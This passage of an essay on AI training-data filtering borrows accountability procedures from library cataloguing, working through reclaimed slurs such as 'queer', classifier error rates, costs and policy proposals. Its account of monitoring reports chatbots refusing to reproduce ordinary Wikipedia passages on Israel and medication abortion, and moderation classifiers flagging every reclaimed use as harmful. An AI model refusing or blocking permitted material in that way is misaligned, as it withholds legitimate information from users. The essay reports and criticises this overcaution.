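A mistaken filter entry generally does more harm than a bad catalogue heading, because a filter usually hides material, while a reader can still find a book under a bad heading. Developers therefore have a stronger duty than cataloguers to follow a procedure. But the kinds of evidence cataloguers use only partly apply to filters.

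Cataloguers can correct some mistakes later because the former heading stays in the record. AI developers need to check more before they filter training data, because deleted text leaves no record unless they log it, and revising the list doesn't change a model that has already been trained.

Because people try to evade filters, which they rarely do with catalogues, it may be justified to withhold a few dangerous entries from publication. Withholding them makes it more important that an independent auditor reviews them.

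AI lists also change faster and act on far more text. The Chinese standard calls for weekly updates to keyword libraries, whereas the Library of Congress takes comments for about a month. A month is too long to wait if people start using a new code word to organise attacks on somebody, which weakens the case for taking comments before every decision. But C4's word list deleted about 30 million documents, so one careless entry can do a great deal of damage. That is a stronger reason to check each entry soon after it is added.

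A public library has a mandate, since elected officials fund it and can question its managers. A company answers mainly to its owners and customers, so it can't tell an angry critic that voters chose the people in charge. It can defend its decision only by pointing to a fair process and good results. That gives it a reason to follow a procedure of this kind, even though nobody can currently make most companies do so and its defenders could say that, without a mandate, it owes the public less.

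Classifiers fit the library model worst because they have no entries to propose, discuss or delete. A written policy seems like a good substitute, since people can amend it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how well that works by giving eight AI systems, four of them built for moderation, 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the communities the slurs target had judged whether each post used the slur abusively or in a reclaimed way, with pride or affection.

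The systems' agreement with the majority of these judges ranged from -0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. Two of the moderation systems, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, couldn't be corrected through their instructions, and WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

Google's ShieldGemma could take a new instruction, so the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language did not violate its policy. Its score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mostly because it became more lenient overall. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for abusive ones. The sample was small, WildGuard's makers designed it for requests to chatbots, and much stronger models have appeared since most of these systems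 came out. Still, the result shows that a company can amend a policy after a hearing and get a different change from the one people asked for.

People should be able to propose and dispute a classifier's test sentences as well as its policy. A test set might include "I'm a proud queer woman" with the answer "allow". Anyone could object to that answer or suggest a harder sentence, and the company could report how many test sentences the classifier got right.

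### What to borrow, adapt and avoid

Developers can borrow the libraries' record-keeping almost unchanged, because a good record is useful whether an entry describes a text or filters it out. Each entry should have a note explaining its purpose, like a library's scope note, and removed entries should stay in the record, as former headings do. Outsiders should be able to propose changes with evidence. Since few people know how to sample a dataset, groups like the funnels could help them. Developers should improve on the Library of Congress's practice by giving reasons when they accept proposals as well as when they reject them.

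Comment periods need an exception for emergencies, in which a developer could add an entry at once, provided it lapses after 30 days unless somebody has checked a sample of what it caught. Warrant, the evidence that justifies an entry, needs to be based on error rates instead of counts of published uses. A developer should also seek comments from both the people a word describes and the people who use it, because those who use it can lose more from a filter.

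Three of the Library's failures would do more harm in AI. It required neutral terms without defining "neutral", and its staff made inconsistent decisions. A developer could define equal treatment numerically, for example as deleting no more than 2 per cent of the harmless documents about any religion.

The Library also deferred automatically to the Board on Geographic Names, even when the Board had only passed on a president's order. Google's engineers similarly used Shutterstock's word list unchanged. A developer can save time by starting from another organisation's list, but should test each disputed entry on its own data before relying on it.

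Finally, the Library sometimes invited comments that could hardly affect the result, as it did with the Gulf of Mexico and form subdivisions. A developer that asks for comments should say what could still change. If a law has already settled the matter, the developer should say so and not ask for comments.

### "Queer", from proposal to review

Suppose a developer publishes a list of words that includes "queer" and deletes every training document that contains any of them. A librarian reads the list and proposes removing "queer" from it. She sends the addresses of a dozen pages that the rule would delete, including a reading list for a university course. The developer publishes her proposal and takes comments for a month.

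For much of the twentieth century, "queer" was a common insult for gay people. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) cites researchers who argue that people have successfully reclaimed it and who rank it among the LGBTQ+ slurs least likely to cause offence. This is good evidence about the word, but the developer also needs evidence about its own documents.

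The developer finds "queer" in 600,000 of the documents, and two people read the same random sample of 400. They judge 20 to be abusive, or 5 per cent, which is compatible with a true share of about 3 to 8 per cent. Without the entry for "queer", the filter would still delete 14 of the 20 abusive documents and 40 of the 380 harmless ones, because they contain other listed words. Removing the entry would let in about 9,000 abusive documents and restore about 510,000 harmless ones, or 57 harmless documents for each abusive one.

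The developer could instead send these documents to a classifier. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two on harmless examples of queer slang. The classifier used for the Dolma dataset wrongly flagged 7.81 per cent, and HateBERT 31.16 per cent. If the error rates were similar on web documents, the Dolma classifier would delete about 40,000 of the harmless documents and HateBERT about 159,000. Even if it caught every abusive document, the Dolma classifier would delete more than four harmless documents for each abusive one. That is too many if the abuse consists of crude insults, as it does in this sample, but it might be acceptable if the documents gave people's home addresses.

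The developer also hears from 30 people whom the word might describe, and makes sure that some of them dislike it. All four people who annotated the slurs for the 2024 study identified with the word "queer", so they couldn't speak for those who reject it. The developer asks each of the 30 whether the word insults them and, separately, whether pages containing it should be deleted. A man who had the word shouted at him in the 1970s might say yes to the first and no to the second, because he wants his account of those years to be kept.

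An AI model could simulate the hearing's participants at much lower cost. But according to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), such simulations still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on disputed ethical questions. The developer could use a simulation to prepare for likely objections, but it shouldn't replace the hearing.

The developer then publishes its decision in a short record.

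| Part of the record | Entry for "queer" |
|---|---|
| Decision | Remove the word from the training-data filter |
| Former use | Deleted every document containing the word |
| Reason | The entry cost about 57 harmless documents for each abusive one that no other entry would catch |
| Objection rejected | Some participants wanted the entry kept because the word still insults them; most of the deleted pages did not use it as an insult |
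| Removal log | 600,000 documents deleted; 519,000 restored; 81,000 still deleted because of other words |
| Models affected | Two existing models, which the change does not repair |
| Appeal | Anyone may appeal within 60 days to a panel outside the data team |
| Next review | In two years, or sooner if more than 15 per cent of a new sample is abusive |
| Government instructions | None received |

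The developer can also use the log to choose which entry to review next. About 60,000 of the documents that remain deleted are harmless, and if "sex" accounts for most of them, the developer should review that entry. Anyone may appeal, because the owner of a deleted page has no way of knowing about the deletion and a researcher or an advocacy group may have to act for the owner. The panel must be able to reverse the decision, or the appeal would be another comment period with no effect.

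The company needs a rule for handling government instructions before it receives any. Suppose an agency complains that a model's answers about queer history are "ideological content" and wants the word "queer" blocked. Under the rule, the company would record who asked, when, on what legal ground, whether it had to comply and which versions of the system it changed. If it complied, it would mark the entry as made under a government order so nobody mistakes it for a decision based on evidence. It would apply the block only in the version the order covers and review it when the order lapses. If the law forbids naming the agency, the company would publish as much as it legally can.

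### The work for 1,000 terms

Most entries would need much less work than "queer". Suppose 700 of a list's 1,000 terms have almost no innocent use, 250 are ambiguous, and 50 are disputed names or words for groups. Reading a sample of 200 documents takes one person an eight-hour day, as estimated earlier.

| Kind of term | Number | Work on each term | Hours per term | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
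| Almost no innocent use | 700 | One person reads 20 documents and writes a short record | 1 | 700 |
| Ambiguous | 250 | Two people read 200 documents each; 4 hours for comments and the record | 20 | 5,000 |
| Disputed | 50 | Two people read 400 documents each; 50 hours for a hearing; 18 hours for the decision and any appeal | 100 | 5,000 |

The total is 10,700 hours, or a year's work for nearly seven people at 1,600 hours each. If each person costs the company $150,000, the whole list costs about $1 million, not counting payments to people who take part in hearings. A large AI company could easily afford this.

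The estimate depends heavily on how many terms are disputed. With 200 disputed terms and 550 easy ones, the work rises to 25,550 hours, or a year's work for about 16 people. A company that wanted the same standard in several languages would have to repeat much of the work for each. AI models could do some of the reading, but the people in charge would first have to check the models' judgments against human readers' judgments, particularly for reclaimed words. Small developers could reuse the published records and test only the entries that matter most in their own data.

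### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently suggested several ways to make filtering more accountable, each of which would meet different parts of Daniels and Sabin's test. Chance and Chang want people to review cases that depend on who is speaking, and communities to help write the policy. They also want companies to audit systems before release, with separate results for each community. This would improve participation and outcomes, but a company would still have to decide who speaks for a community.

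*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which moderators write their rules as instructions to a language model. Anyone can edit such rules quickly, but the model may not follow them reliably, and instructions from the company that made the model take priority over the moderators'. The researchers conclude that AI should only assist people, because a model can't take responsibility for a decision, and that people should be able to contest the result. They also worry that volunteers who stop applying their community's rules will lose the knowledge they need to revise them.

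Their approach is the closest to cataloguing, where people discuss difficult cases and change the rules as they go. It suits a forum with a few hundred disputed posts a week. Nobody could apply it to every page in a training dataset, so people would have to judge samples and rules instead.

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) proposes filtering content separately for each user, according to a profile of what that person finds harmful, so users would not have to agree on what is harmful. One AI agent simulates the user's point of view, others supply expertise on particular kinds of content, and a manager agent coordinates them. A gay man who hates the word "queer" could then avoid it without hiding it from anyone else.

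Personal filters would work well for disagreements about what people want to see. They can't settle what goes into the training data, because all users share the same model. They also don't protect someone from abuse in messages that person never sees. And a company would have to keep a record of each user's sensitivities, which could reveal a person's religion, sexuality or past trauma.

Outsiders can also check a company's models without its permission. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a public monitoring system. Every two weeks it asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and records refusals. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began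 refusing passages on medication abortion. OpenAI had not announced either change.

AI Watchman can show that something changed but not why. The abortion refusals began around when Texas legislators passed a bill on mailing abortion pills, but that may be a coincidence. Refusal rates may also be different for ordinary questions, since people rarely ask a chatbot to copy out an encyclopedia. Still, this is the only one of the four proposals that is already working without any company's agreement. Combined with published records like the one for "queer", it would let outsiders check whether a system had changed when the company said it hadn't.

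### Leaving the decision to companies or legislatures

There is a reasonable case for letting companies choose their own lists. They understand their systems and can act quickly, and users who dislike one chatbot can try another. If several companies make different choices, no single mistake affects everyone. A formal procedure costs money, can attract organised campaigns, and gives officials a convenient way to apply pressure. A company that runs a reading app for young children should be able to block swear words without a public hearing.

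Competition works less well when users can't see what they are choosing between. Users can't compare chatbots by the pages missing from their training data, and the owners of those pages may not be customers. Companies also share datasets and classifiers, so their lists may vary less than their products. When lists vary, users may not have chosen the difference. Chance and Chang found that the systems differed so much that what happened to a post could depend more on which supplier a platform used than on the platform's stated policy.

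A legislature has a better claim to decide for everyone. Voters can remove its members, courts in many countries can protect minorities from its laws, and it can force companies to comply. It should decide which content is unlawful. But legislators are badly placed to keep a list of individual words up to date, and the three heading disputes give little reason to think politicians would look at the evidence first. A legislature in one country also has no mandate from a chatbot's users in other countries.

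Legislators would do better to require a procedure and leave the choice of words to the people who follow it. Congress did something like this in its 2017 directions to the Library of Congress. A similar law for AI could require large developers to keep records, give reasons, hear appeals and admit auditors, which would provide the enforcement that Daniels and Sabin call for. It should also require developers to record any instructions they receive from the government that passed it.

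Such a law would need to exempt small projects. The number of people who use models trained on the filtered data would be a better test of size than the number of staff, since the small team behind C4 made a dataset that Google later used for a second model.
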